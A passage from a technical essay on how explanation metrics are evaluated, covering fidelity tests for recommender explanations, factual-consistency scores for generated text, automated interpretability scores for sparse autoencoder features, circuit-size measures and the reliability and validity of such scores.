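*A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Barkan, Bogina et al., 2024) proposed deletion tests for recommenders and LXR, a neural network that learns to produce the importance scores. Tests of this kind come from computer vision, and *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations* (Baklanov, Bogina et al., 2025) found three faults in them.

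The tests mix items that support the recommendation with items that count against it. In the first row of the five-film table, the last step removes *The Notebook*, which raises *Gravity*'s score from 0.10 to 0.30. This makes the average worse, even though the method correctly ranked *The Notebook* last.

They also average over the whole history, while a website would show a user two or three films. Three of the five values in each row come from steps beyond the second film.

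These tests also delete a fixed percentage of a user's history at each step, whatever its length. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which re-tested eleven explanation methods, still removes 10% at a time. Its MovieLens 1M users have 95 films each on average, so the first step removes about nine films at once. The order of those nine has no effect on the score, even though they are the only films a user would ever see in an explanation. Its Amazon Fashion users average between five and six items, so each step should remove about half an item.

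Baklanov and colleagues fix the number of items in the explanation instead. Call that number *K*ₑ. Let *x* be the full history, *x*₋ the history without the *K*ₑ most important items, and *x*₊ a history with only those items. *f* is the recommender's score for the recommended item and *rank* is its position in the list. As *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* restates them, the new metrics are

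$$POS@K_r,K_e = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } rank(x_-) \le K_r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad CDCG@K_e = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+rank(x_-))}$$

$$DEL@K_e = \frac{f(x_-)}{f(x)} \qquad INS@K_e = \frac{f(x_+)}{f(x)}$$

Low values are good for every score except INS. With two films allowed, DEL for *Gravity* is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. If *Gravity* falls from first place to seventh, CDCG drops from 1 to 0.33, and POS is 0 (a success) for a top-five list but 1 (a failure) for a top-ten list.

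These formulas fix most of the problems, but INS still has the first one. With only *Alien* and *Apollo 13* in the history, *Gravity* scores 0.90 and INS is 1.125. It exceeds 1 because *The Notebook* has also been removed. Values can be much higher in practice. For one neural recommender on MovieLens 1M, the best method had an average INS of 3.6 with two films, so the recommended film's score was, on average, more than three times as high with those two films as with the whole history. Some of that increase could come from how the recommender handles short histories in general, regardless of which two films the method picked.

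Removing a fixed number of items is also inconsistent, because two films are a much larger share of a short history than of a long one. With matrix factorisation, removing the best method's two items left the recommendation in the top five for 97.5% of users on MovieLens 1M and for 72.2% on Yahoo! Music, where histories are much shorter (about 27 items on average in the version that Nguyen and colleagues used). The gap is therefore weak evidence that the explanations were better on Yahoo! Music.

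### Whether the ranking of methods holds

That best method is SPINRec, which Barkan, Schein and colleagues published in November 2025. It starts from another user's history and moves in small steps towards the history of the user in question. A film's importance is the total effect of its changes on the predicted score along the way. Starting from another user's history lets SPINRec assign importance to some films the user has not watched, which matters because recommenders also learn from what people have not watched. With an empty starting history, which would be simpler, those films would stay at zero throughout and get no credit or blame. SPINRec repeats the calculation from several other users' histories (gains level off at about ten) and keeps the result that scores best on a fidelity metric.

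The last step makes the comparison with other methods somewhat unfair. SPINRec generates about ten candidate explanations and keeps the one that scores best on the same kind of test used in the evaluation, while plain path integration from an empty history (PI) generates only one. Part of SPINRec's lead over PI may therefore come from this selection rather than from better starting points. Researchers could check this by giving every method ten candidates, or by selecting with one metric and reporting another.

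The experiments covered three recommenders: matrix factorisation; a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a user's history into a few numbers and reconstructs it; and neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which adds a neural network to matrix factorisation. The matrix factorisation model computed the user's embedding from the history, because hiding films would not change an embedding fixed during training. The datasets were MovieLens 1M, Yahoo! Music and Pinterest, and the Pinterest results are in an online repository. Each explanation concerned the user's top recommendation.

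SPINRec came first or tied for first in almost all the printed results. The order below first place depends on the test. These are the positions of all ten methods for the VAE on MovieLens 1M, where "removal" means checking whether the film stays in the top five and "keeping" means INS or its whole-history equivalent.

| Method | Whole history, removal | Whole history, keeping | Two films, removal | Two films, keeping |
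|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FIA | 2 | 2= | 2 | 5 |
| PI | 3 | 2= | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSHAP | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| LIRE | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| LXR | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Cosine similarity | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| ACCENT | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LIME-RS | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| SHAP | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

LXR ranks seventh when the two films it picks are removed from the user's history and second when only those two are kept. Cosine similarity, which sorts the history by likeness to the recommended film without testing the effect of any change, moves from sixth to third. The ranks probably differ because the two tests measure different properties. If a user has watched twenty space films, any two may be enough to get *Gravity* recommended, but removing two leaves eighteen, so the film may still be recommended. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) calls these properties sufficiency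 (the kept films are enough) and necessity (the removed films were needed). It measures both and reports their harmonic mean, which doesn't show which one an explanation lacks.

The number of films allowed in an explanation matters less in these results. For NCF on the same data, increasing it from two to four moves cosine similarity from fourth to sixth in the removal test and leaves the top three unchanged.

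Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal with the older percentage tests. For matrix factorisation on MovieLens 1M with top-three lists, LXR was the best of four methods when the films it marked as important were removed first, and the worst when the films it marked as unimportant were removed first. The results also depended on the recommender. On the Amazon data, LXR did well with matrix factorisation and the VAE, but LIME-RS beat it by a wide margin on the DiffRec recommender.

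#### When the method chooses the length

Some methods return a set of items to remove instead of a ranking, so the method also determines the length of the explanation. On MovieLens 1M with matrix factorisation, ACCENT returned one film on average, and removing it pushed 18% of recommendations out of the top three. LXR returned eleven, and removing them pushed out 81%. Which method is better depends on whether one cares more about keeping explanations short or about how often removing the items displaces the recommendation.

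In the degenerate case, a method names the user's whole history as the explanation. C2Explainer, which explains recommenders built on the graph of all users and items, can change even more than that. It displaced 98% of recommendations on MovieLens 1M, but its explanations averaged 222,185 changes on a dataset of 575,128 interactions. Readers can see this only because Nguyen and colleagues report the number of changes alongside the success rate.

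The definition of success can vary too. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) explain why one item ranks above another, and an explanation succeeds if removing the items it names reverses their order. Suppose removing *Contact* lowers the score of *Gravity* to 0.70 but does not affect the film ranked below it, which scores 0.75. The two films swap places, so the explanation passes this test. It fails the ordinary test because *Gravity* remains above the cut-off of 0.50.

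### Written explanations and their facts

Many recent recommenders explain themselves in sentences, such as "you will like this case because it is slim and fits well". There is no ranked list of films to delete here, so researchers compare the text with a reference text. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, built their references from Amazon reviews in five product categories:

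1. They chose ten topics for each category, such as fit and material for clothing.
2. An LLM extracted single-fact statements on those topics from each review and labelled them positive, negative or neutral. A review of a sweater might yield a cute design (positive), cheap-feeling material (negative) and true to size (neutral), while the remark that it was a gift drops out.
3. A fixed rule joined the statements into a paragraph about what the user would like, would dislike and would not mind.

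They then compared the output of six explanation models with these paragraphs. BERTScore, a common similarity measure, uses embeddings that reflect meaning in context to match each word in one text with the closest word in the other, and combines the matches into a score. The six models scored between 0.81 and 0.90. They also measured factual precision by having a second LLM score whether the reference supported each statement in the generated explanation. Average precision ranged from 4.38% to 32.88%. Recall, the share of the reference's statements that the explanation covered, ranged from 0.27% to 29.86%.

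An explanation can be similar to its reference and still be wrong, since "the material feels soft" and "the material feels cheap" share nearly all their words. The references also share sentence frames, so a model that has learned the frames probably gets a good part of its BERTScore from them alone. Scoring each explanation against the reference for a different product would show how much of the score comes from the frames.

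Even when precision is low, the unsupported statements may be true, because the reference contains only what one buyer wrote. If an explanation correctly says that a phone case has a card slot, but the reviewer mentioned only the colour, the statement counts as unsupported. Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein (2025), in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, add that people rarely review a product that merely met their expectations, so reviews lean towards very good and very bad opinions.

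Kabongo and Guigue have a second set of measures that can detect contradiction. A smaller language model estimates whether one statement entails or contradicts another, and each generated statement gets the value for its best match in the reference. For XRec, the newest of the six models, entailment minus contradiction was negative on average in four of the five categories, which means that even the most favourable reference statement contradicted XRec's statements more than it supported them, on average.

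The trouble is that the two kinds of precision disagree about which model is best. On phones and accessories the order almost exactly reverses.

| Model | Precision, LLM judge | Precision, entailment |
|---|---|---|
| XRec | 32.3% | 10.4% |
| Att2Seq | 28.2% | 11.0% |
| CER | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| PETER | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| PEPLER | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| NRT | 11.1% | 24.8% |

Kabongo and Guigue consider the LLM scores more stable. They point out that the LLM is given the whole reference while the entailment model is given one pair of statements at a time, and that a model can inflate its entailment precision by writing a few statements that are common in the data. NRT fits that description, since its entailment recall in this category was 3.7%. Even a system that wrote "it works well" under every product could have respectable precision. The safer conclusion is that all six models do badly, since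 they score poorly on both measures.

Neither measure involves the recommender. A statement can match the buyer's review perfectly even if the recommender picked the product for another reason, so factual precision can't replace a deletion test.

#### The Veracity measure

*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (Son and Bolton, 2025) proposes a score called Veracity for explanations like "this film has feature X, which you like". Computing it involves checking separately whether the film has the feature and whether the user likes it, then combining the answers into hit and false-alarm rates and a value between 0.5 (no better than chance) and 1. Checking the two separately is useful, but the evidence for the score is thin, consisting of four constructed cases of 30 explanations each, with no human ratings. Features picked at random scored 0.532 under a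 strict rule for half-right explanations and 0.675 under a lenient one. The printed formula also has a serious flaw. It adds the same kind of term whether hits or false alarms are more frequent, so a system with no hits and nothing but false alarms scores 1. Subtracting the term when false alarms are more frequent would give that system 0.

### Averages over users, and the users themselves

Each of these scores is computed for a single explanation, and papers report the average. An average DEL of 0.5 could mean that every explanation names films that account for half the recommendation, or that half the explanations are perfect and half are useless. When Nguyen and colleagues removed LXR's most important films first on MovieLens 1M, the scores varied widely, with an average of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The average also depends on which recommendations are explained. In their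 tests of recommenders that read only the user's history, items in fifth place were easier to dislodge than items in first place, so studies of top recommendations and studies of whole lists will report different values for the same method.

A good average means that the method usually finds influential items for users like those in the test. It is not a global explanation, so it can't show, for example, whether the recommender favours blockbusters. If a recommender shows everyone the most popular films, removing films from a user's history changes none of the scores, so DEL is 1 for every explanation and all methods look equally bad. INS is also 1, which looks perfect, because the recommendation is just as strong when the history contains only two films, whichever two they are. The correct explanation, that the film is popular, gets no score because it names nothing in the history.

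*How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) compared fixed templates with explanations written by LLMs. An LLM judge rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. One of the recommenders chose items by popularity, ignoring the user's tastes. For this recommender, templates that said the item had broad appeal averaged 1.93 on music and 2.34 on films, while explanations by GPT-4.1-mini that appealed to the user's tastes averaged 4.03 to 4.18. On music, the template scored 1.01 for transparency, even though it described the recommender accurately, and the personalized explanations scored 3.40 to 3.71. The judge was given the user's profile, the item and the explanation, so it could check whether an explanation suited the user but not whether it was true of the recommender. The judge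 was also the same model that had written the explanations.

Oshchepkov and Tommasel cite a user study by Lubos and others in which people generally preferred LLM explanations to templates, and early work by Herlocker and others in which explanations raised acceptance and trust. These effects are real, and deletion tests can't measure them. But a person who sees only the finished sentence can be fooled in much the same way as the LLM judge, so a high satisfaction rating is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate.

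Both kinds of evidence are rarely available for the same explanation. Wardatzky and colleagues read 1,012 papers for a survey and report that papers with new explanation methods mostly test the raw output, such as a list of importance scores, while user studies test finished explanations that the researchers have often made up for the purpose. A method can therefore do well in deletion tests even if no one has read its explanations, and a format that does well in user studies can be one that no method is able to fill truthfully.

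They also warn that asking people how much an explanation improved their understanding can give different results from testing their understanding before and after they see it. Testing is fairly easy with the recommenders in this section, because a deletion test already provides the correct answers. One could tell people that *Gravity* was recommended because of *Alien* and *Apollo 13*, ask whether it would stay on the list if they removed *Alien* from their history, and compare their answers with what the recommender does.

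## Scores for the features inside neural networks

A deletion test compares what goes into a model with what comes out. Other scores concern the parts in between. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, units that each combine numbers from the previous layer into one new number, the neuron's activation. A language model calculates these activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular mix of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find those directions. It rewrites a layer's list of activations *x* as a sum:

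$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Each *d*ⱼ is a direction, which researchers call a feature. Its activation, *z*ⱼ, measures how strongly the feature is present. Training reduces the error of the sum while keeping most activations at zero for any one token. One autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand.

### Describing features automatically

Researchers therefore leave the describing to language models. One model, the explainer, writes a description of a feature, and another, the scorer, uses the description to predict when the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets out an early version:

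1. Run 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens through the network and record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to run from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and ask when the feature is active.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5, which predicts the activation on each token of a few test fragments.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual activations.

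Half of the test fragments come from those that strongly activate the feature, and half are random. A purely random sample of 640 tokens would probably contain strong activations of only the most common features.

Four scores are now in use, and they reward different things:

- Simulation is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. It rewards a description that says where the feature is active and how strongly.
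- Detection has the scorer sort whole texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. It rewards naming the right kind of text.
- Fuzzing marks some words in each text, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. It rewards naming the right words.
- Purity has the scorer rate how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score is high if the texts with the strongest activations all express it, and low if unrelated texts activate the feature just as strongly.

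Simulation and purity compare the scorer's answers with the size of the activations. Detection and fuzzing need only yes-or-no answers, and guessing would score 0.5 on either.

Suppose a feature is active only on the word "over" in cricket reports, where it means a set of six balls. The test has ten cricket texts with one such word each, and ten random texts, three of which use "over" in its everyday sense. Every text has 32 words. For fuzzing, five of the cricket texts have "over" marked and five have another cricket word, such as "wicket". A scorer that took each description literally would produce these scores:

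| Description | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Text about cricket" | 0.13 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "The word 'over'" | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.92 |

The broad description scores perfectly on detection and purity but no better than guessing on fuzzing, because "wicket" is as much about cricket as "over" is. Its detection score would fall if the random texts included a cricket report without the word "over", but ten random texts rarely will. The narrow description has the opposite strengths. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that descriptions naming words without their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the words are common, and suggests checking both.

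Papers also use different calculations for scores with the same name. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the automated interpretability score is the share of texts that the scorer classifies correctly. If only a tenth of the test texts activate the feature, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 0.9, regardless of the description. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but tests on 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts, so the same scorer would get 0.5. Papers also differ in which examples they give the explainer. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses ten activating and ten random texts, while many other pipelines use only activating ones.

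### How much the pipeline affects the score

In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They scored autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active features per experiment. Each experiment varied one thing:

- the texts, which came from the Pile (mixed web text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code;
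- the draw, with five random selections of ten texts from each feature's 100 strongest;
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description;
- the type of autoencoder (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or standard).

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The table shows the estimated share of the variation in scores that comes from each source, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

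| Score | Texts | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Type of autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38%, 39% | 50%, 47% | 5%, 5% | 4%, 5% | 2%, 3% |
| Detection | 60%, 46% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 9% | 8%, 13% | 1%, 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48%, 29% | 11%, 8% | 11%, 6% | 29%, 57% | 0%, 0% |
| Purity | 24%, 23% | 63%, 62% | 7%, 9% | 7%, 5% | 0%, 1% |

The first four sources together outweigh the type of autoencoder in every case. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw's share for simulation on Pythia, but they support the same conclusion. Each row sums to about 100%, so the shares leave out lasting differences between features. A share of 2% therefore means that the type of autoencoder matters little compared with the other four sources, not that it accounts for 2% of all variation.

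A second measure, the intraclass correlation, does include those lasting differences. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes, and around 0 if a feature's scores are no more alike than scores from different features. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
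| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Some change between texts is legitimate, since a feature for assembly code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but there is no similar justification for changes between draws. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. That consistency is less impressive because, with ten texts of each kind and yes-or-no answers, the detection score can only change in steps of 0.05.

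Fuzzing's averages were all between about 0.51 and 0.57, close to guessing. When nearly every feature gets about the same score, small errors are enough to change the ranking, so the low values in the fuzzing column may reflect this particular set-up more than fuzzing in general.

#### Two oddities in the draws

The effect of the draw also looks too large to be ordinary sampling luck. These are the average simulation scores over all features in each draw:

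| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (239 features) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B (159 features) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The averages vary by more than 0.5, in the same pattern for two unrelated models, and purity shows this pattern too. If each feature had its own independent draw, chance differences would nearly cancel out, and the averages would differ by a few hundredths. One possible cause is that a shared random seed picked texts from the same positions in every feature's list.

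The printed simulation prompt may add to the noise because it specifies one number per text, although van der Ben and colleagues define the score over tokens. With 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.23 by chance, compared with 0.04 for 640 pairs.

Both oddities suggest that the draw's share would be smaller in a pipeline without them. But a shift that affects all features equally can't change which ones score highest, and on Pythia the top ten features by simulation score in one draw shared, on average, fewer than one feature with the top ten in another. By comparison, about nine of the top ten by detection score stayed the same after a paraphrase. Picking individual features to study or edit based on one draw is therefore risky.

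#### Comparing autoencoders

The averages for the three types of autoencoder are no easier to interpret.

| Type | Simulation, Pythia | Detection, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.508 | 0.700 |
| Matryoshka | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.619 |
| Standard | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.637 | 0.618 |

On both models, the type with the lowest simulation score has the highest detection score. The BatchTopK autoencoder for Apertus averaged 0.672 on simulation in the explainer experiment, which also used the Pile and Gemini Flash. Its two simulation averages differ by as much as those of the best and worst types.

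Van der Ben and colleagues advise researchers to repeat the scoring with several draws before comparing autoencoders. They recommend caution with the results if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also ask papers to report the texts, how the examples were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. Passing the check shows only that a score is repeatable. They tested one scorer and one layer of each model and don't claim their figures carry over to other scorers or layers.

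### Networks that have learned nothing

A repeatable score could still be high for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. An LLM described 100 features from each autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

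In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. This can't be the result of lenient scoring, because a control version scored close to chance. The control was the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by new random noise at every occurrence, so its input didn't identify the words. In the smallest models, random versions scored lower than trained ones. An earlier test by Trenton Bricken and others on a single-layer network had also distinguished trained from random versions.

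A random network can score well because it processes the same word in the same way each time. An autoencoder can find a feature that is active on the word *cat*, and that description is accurate. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random versions, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. An accurate description earns the same fuzzing score for either kind of feature. A high average therefore shows that the features follow describable patterns, but not that training produced those patterns. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones.

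Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B with some parts restricted to random values, and scored 200 features from each. A normal BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.90, and one whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points averaged 0.88.

The directions were only loosely constrained, since each could turn by up to 37 degrees. That leaves plenty of room for learning, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. A stricter version, which fixed at random what each feature responds to, did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The experiment shows that an average near 0.9 doesn't require freely learned directions, but it doesn't show that random ones are as good.

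### What an average over features leaves out

An average score covers only the features that someone could score. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active at least once in van der Ben and colleagues' sample of the Pile, only 143 were active in at least ten texts. A pipeline that requires ten examples would drop the 115 rarest features.

The average also ignores whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The usual measure of how much it reproduces is explained variance, the R² between the sum of features and the network's activations. One of Korznikov and colleagues' normally trained autoencoders reached 0.85. The remaining 15% of the variance belongs to no feature, so it has no description and can't lower the average, even if the network relies on it.

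High explained variance doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth found 43%.

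Averaging the scores for individual feature descriptions leaves out the connections between features. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about medicine doses from adults but refuses them from children might have one feature for dose questions and another for users who are children. Both features could have perfect descriptions, giving an average score of 1, but neither description would contain the rule that combines them. Leo Gao, in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes having few features active at once, which makes each easier to describe, from having few interactions between features, which makes the computation easier to follow.

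Tools that trace interactions between features can also misrepresent them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests these transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but span several layers, on a toy network whose computation is known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of single steps that matched the network's outputs but left out the intermediate steps.

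### The size of the smallest circuit

A circuit is a set of parts that is enough for a network to do one task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, score a whole network by how small its circuits are, much as one might count the leaves of a decision tree. Their networks are small language models that learned from Python code while most of their weights stayed at zero. The score takes four steps:

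1. Choose a task with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.
2. Search for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar units) that still does the task, with every other node held at its average activation. The target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
3. Count the edges, which are the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes.
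4. Take the geometric mean of the counts over 20 tasks.

The geometric mean reduces the effect of a single task with an unusually large circuit. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean of the edge counts is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with equal overall performance. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. In it, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and a later part of the network copies the type from the opening mark. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

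This definition can rank two networks in the opposite order from an average over features. Suppose network A has 10,000 features with perfect descriptions but uses 5,000 of them for every task, while network B does each task with 12 nodes, half of which nobody can describe. A has the higher average score, but B has the smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues concede that compact circuits don't fully capture what people mean by interpretability. A small circuit also covers only its own task, so *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones have their own explanation.

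#### Counting weights or nodes

Removing weights from a network almost automatically reduces the number of edges in its circuits, so it matters what is counted. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of an image classifier's weights after training and looked for the circuits behind its decisions about 100 kinds of object. Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their own model's decisions equally well, since a circuit can be smaller just because it is less faithful.

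| Share of weights removed | Weights in the circuits | Nodes in the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | About 3 times fewer | Slightly more |
| 90% | About 9 times fewer | Slightly more |

The original model's circuits contained 15% of its 74,160 nodes on average, or about 11,100. The main pruned models used roughly 420 to 620 more nodes, so pruning made the classifier slightly less interpretable by this count, although it was far more interpretable by the other count. Zhang prefers to count nodes because they are the units a reader has to understand.

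This doesn't overturn the result for language models that are sparse from the start. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated that work, measuring circuit size by counting nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third. The choice of nodes also matters. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features, which weakens the case for assuming that circuits need such features.

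#### Small circuits that the network does not use

Drori's main finding is that the search can produce a circuit for something the network doesn't do. In the real task, the model continued a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and about 10 nodes were enough. Drori then made up a nonsense task, where the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A comment on the post suggests that this happens because many parts of a large network cancel each other out, so choosing which ones to delete can produce almost any result.

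Circuit size also depends on the rules for deleting nodes, even when the network under study is the same. Setting deleted nodes to zero usually gave smaller circuits than holding them at their average. Letting the network rescale its remaining activations, which amplifies the few surviving nodes, also usually gave smaller circuits.

A circuit's size also doesn't show how it behaves outside the examples used to find it. Drori searched 100 times for a circuit that picks "him" or "her" to match the first of two names in a sentence, using only sentences with one male and one female name. Seventy-seven searches met the target. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits chose the opposite of the second name's gender, which gives the right answer only when the two names differ in gender.

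Testing a circuit's predictions on new inputs can catch this kind of error. Gao and colleagues did so with a circuit that determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The full model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

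## How to test whether a score depends on its definition

Gao and colleagues tested a circuit by deriving a prediction from it and checking whether the full model behaved that way. Researchers can test a score similarly. They can predict what results it should give in particular situations if it measures the property it is named after, then set up those situations and check the results. Social scientists have long tested their measures this way, and several groups have applied these methods to interpretability scores.

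### Reliability and construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses "construct" to mean something that researchers theorise about but can't observe, such as socioeconomic status, which they have to infer from facts such as income, education and occupation. Interpretability is also a construct, so questions of reliability and construct validity apply to any score for it. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same value. Construct validity is the extent to which the value tracks the property the score is named after.

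Height is a simple example. Repeated measurements with a ruler vary a little, but their average approaches the true height. Jacobs and Wallach contrast this with the heights people report on dating websites. Both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging more profiles does not remove that error. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) gives a practical reason to distinguish these two kinds of error. If a measure is only unreliable, the idea behind it may still be sound and just need a better implementation.

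A fixed formula gives a fixed model the same score on every run, so MEP is perfectly repeatable even at thresholds where a single one-star rating makes a film explainable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) state that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be valid. They studied scores for saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel of an image influenced a classifier. Their methods involved no randomness, so they tested reliability by checking whether different images produced the same ranking of saliency methods.

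Validity is harder to check because nobody has the true values. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several indirect checks from Jacobs and Wallach's framework:

- Content validity means that the score covers every relevant part of the construct. A count of tree leaves ignores how hard each question is.
- Convergent validity means that the score correlates with other measures of the same construct.
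- Predictive validity means that the score predicts something observable, such as how many mistakes readers make.
- Hypothesis validity means that the score supports what researchers already have good reason to believe.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, tested the reliability of measures that score neurons and autoencoder features in a small language model. They required a reliability of at least 0.9, where 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from real differences between features. Four measures failed, including a simulation score that changed too much when they repeated the measurement.

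The simulation score still correlated at 0.70 with human ratings of how readable each feature's inputs were. The measure that Li and colleagues recommend instead, based on the similarity of the words that activate a feature, correlated at 0.68. A noisy score can therefore contain useful information, and averaging several runs might have made this one reliable enough. The replacement is cheaper, since the simulation score cost about $1 per feature.

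### A procedure in five steps

These checks suggest a procedure that works for most interpretability scores:

1. Look for a degenerate case.
2. Vary every threshold and free parameter.
3. Score a random or null model.
4. Compare the rankings that rival definitions produce.
5. Compare the score with how people do on a task.

A degenerate case proves that a high score doesn't establish the property. Tomsett and colleagues mention a saliency map that gives every pixel the same importance, which satisfies three of the formal requirements proposed for explanations but tells the reader nothing. The Pointing-Game metric, which checks whether the most important pixel lies inside the object in the picture, also has a degenerate case. If the object fills 80% of the picture, a pixel picked at random passes 80% of the time. Such cases don't show that a score ranks ordinary explanations wrongly, and a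 score with no known degenerate case may have one that nobody has thought of yet.

Varying a metric's parameters shows how much a result depends on the researcher's choices. For deletion tests on images, Tomsett and colleagues replaced the deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour or with random colours, and noted that most earlier papers hadn't explained their choice. They found that such details can change the measured fidelity significantly. If a ranking stays the same under every reasonable setting, the choice of setting doesn't matter for that comparison, but if it changes, the experiment doesn't show which setting is right.

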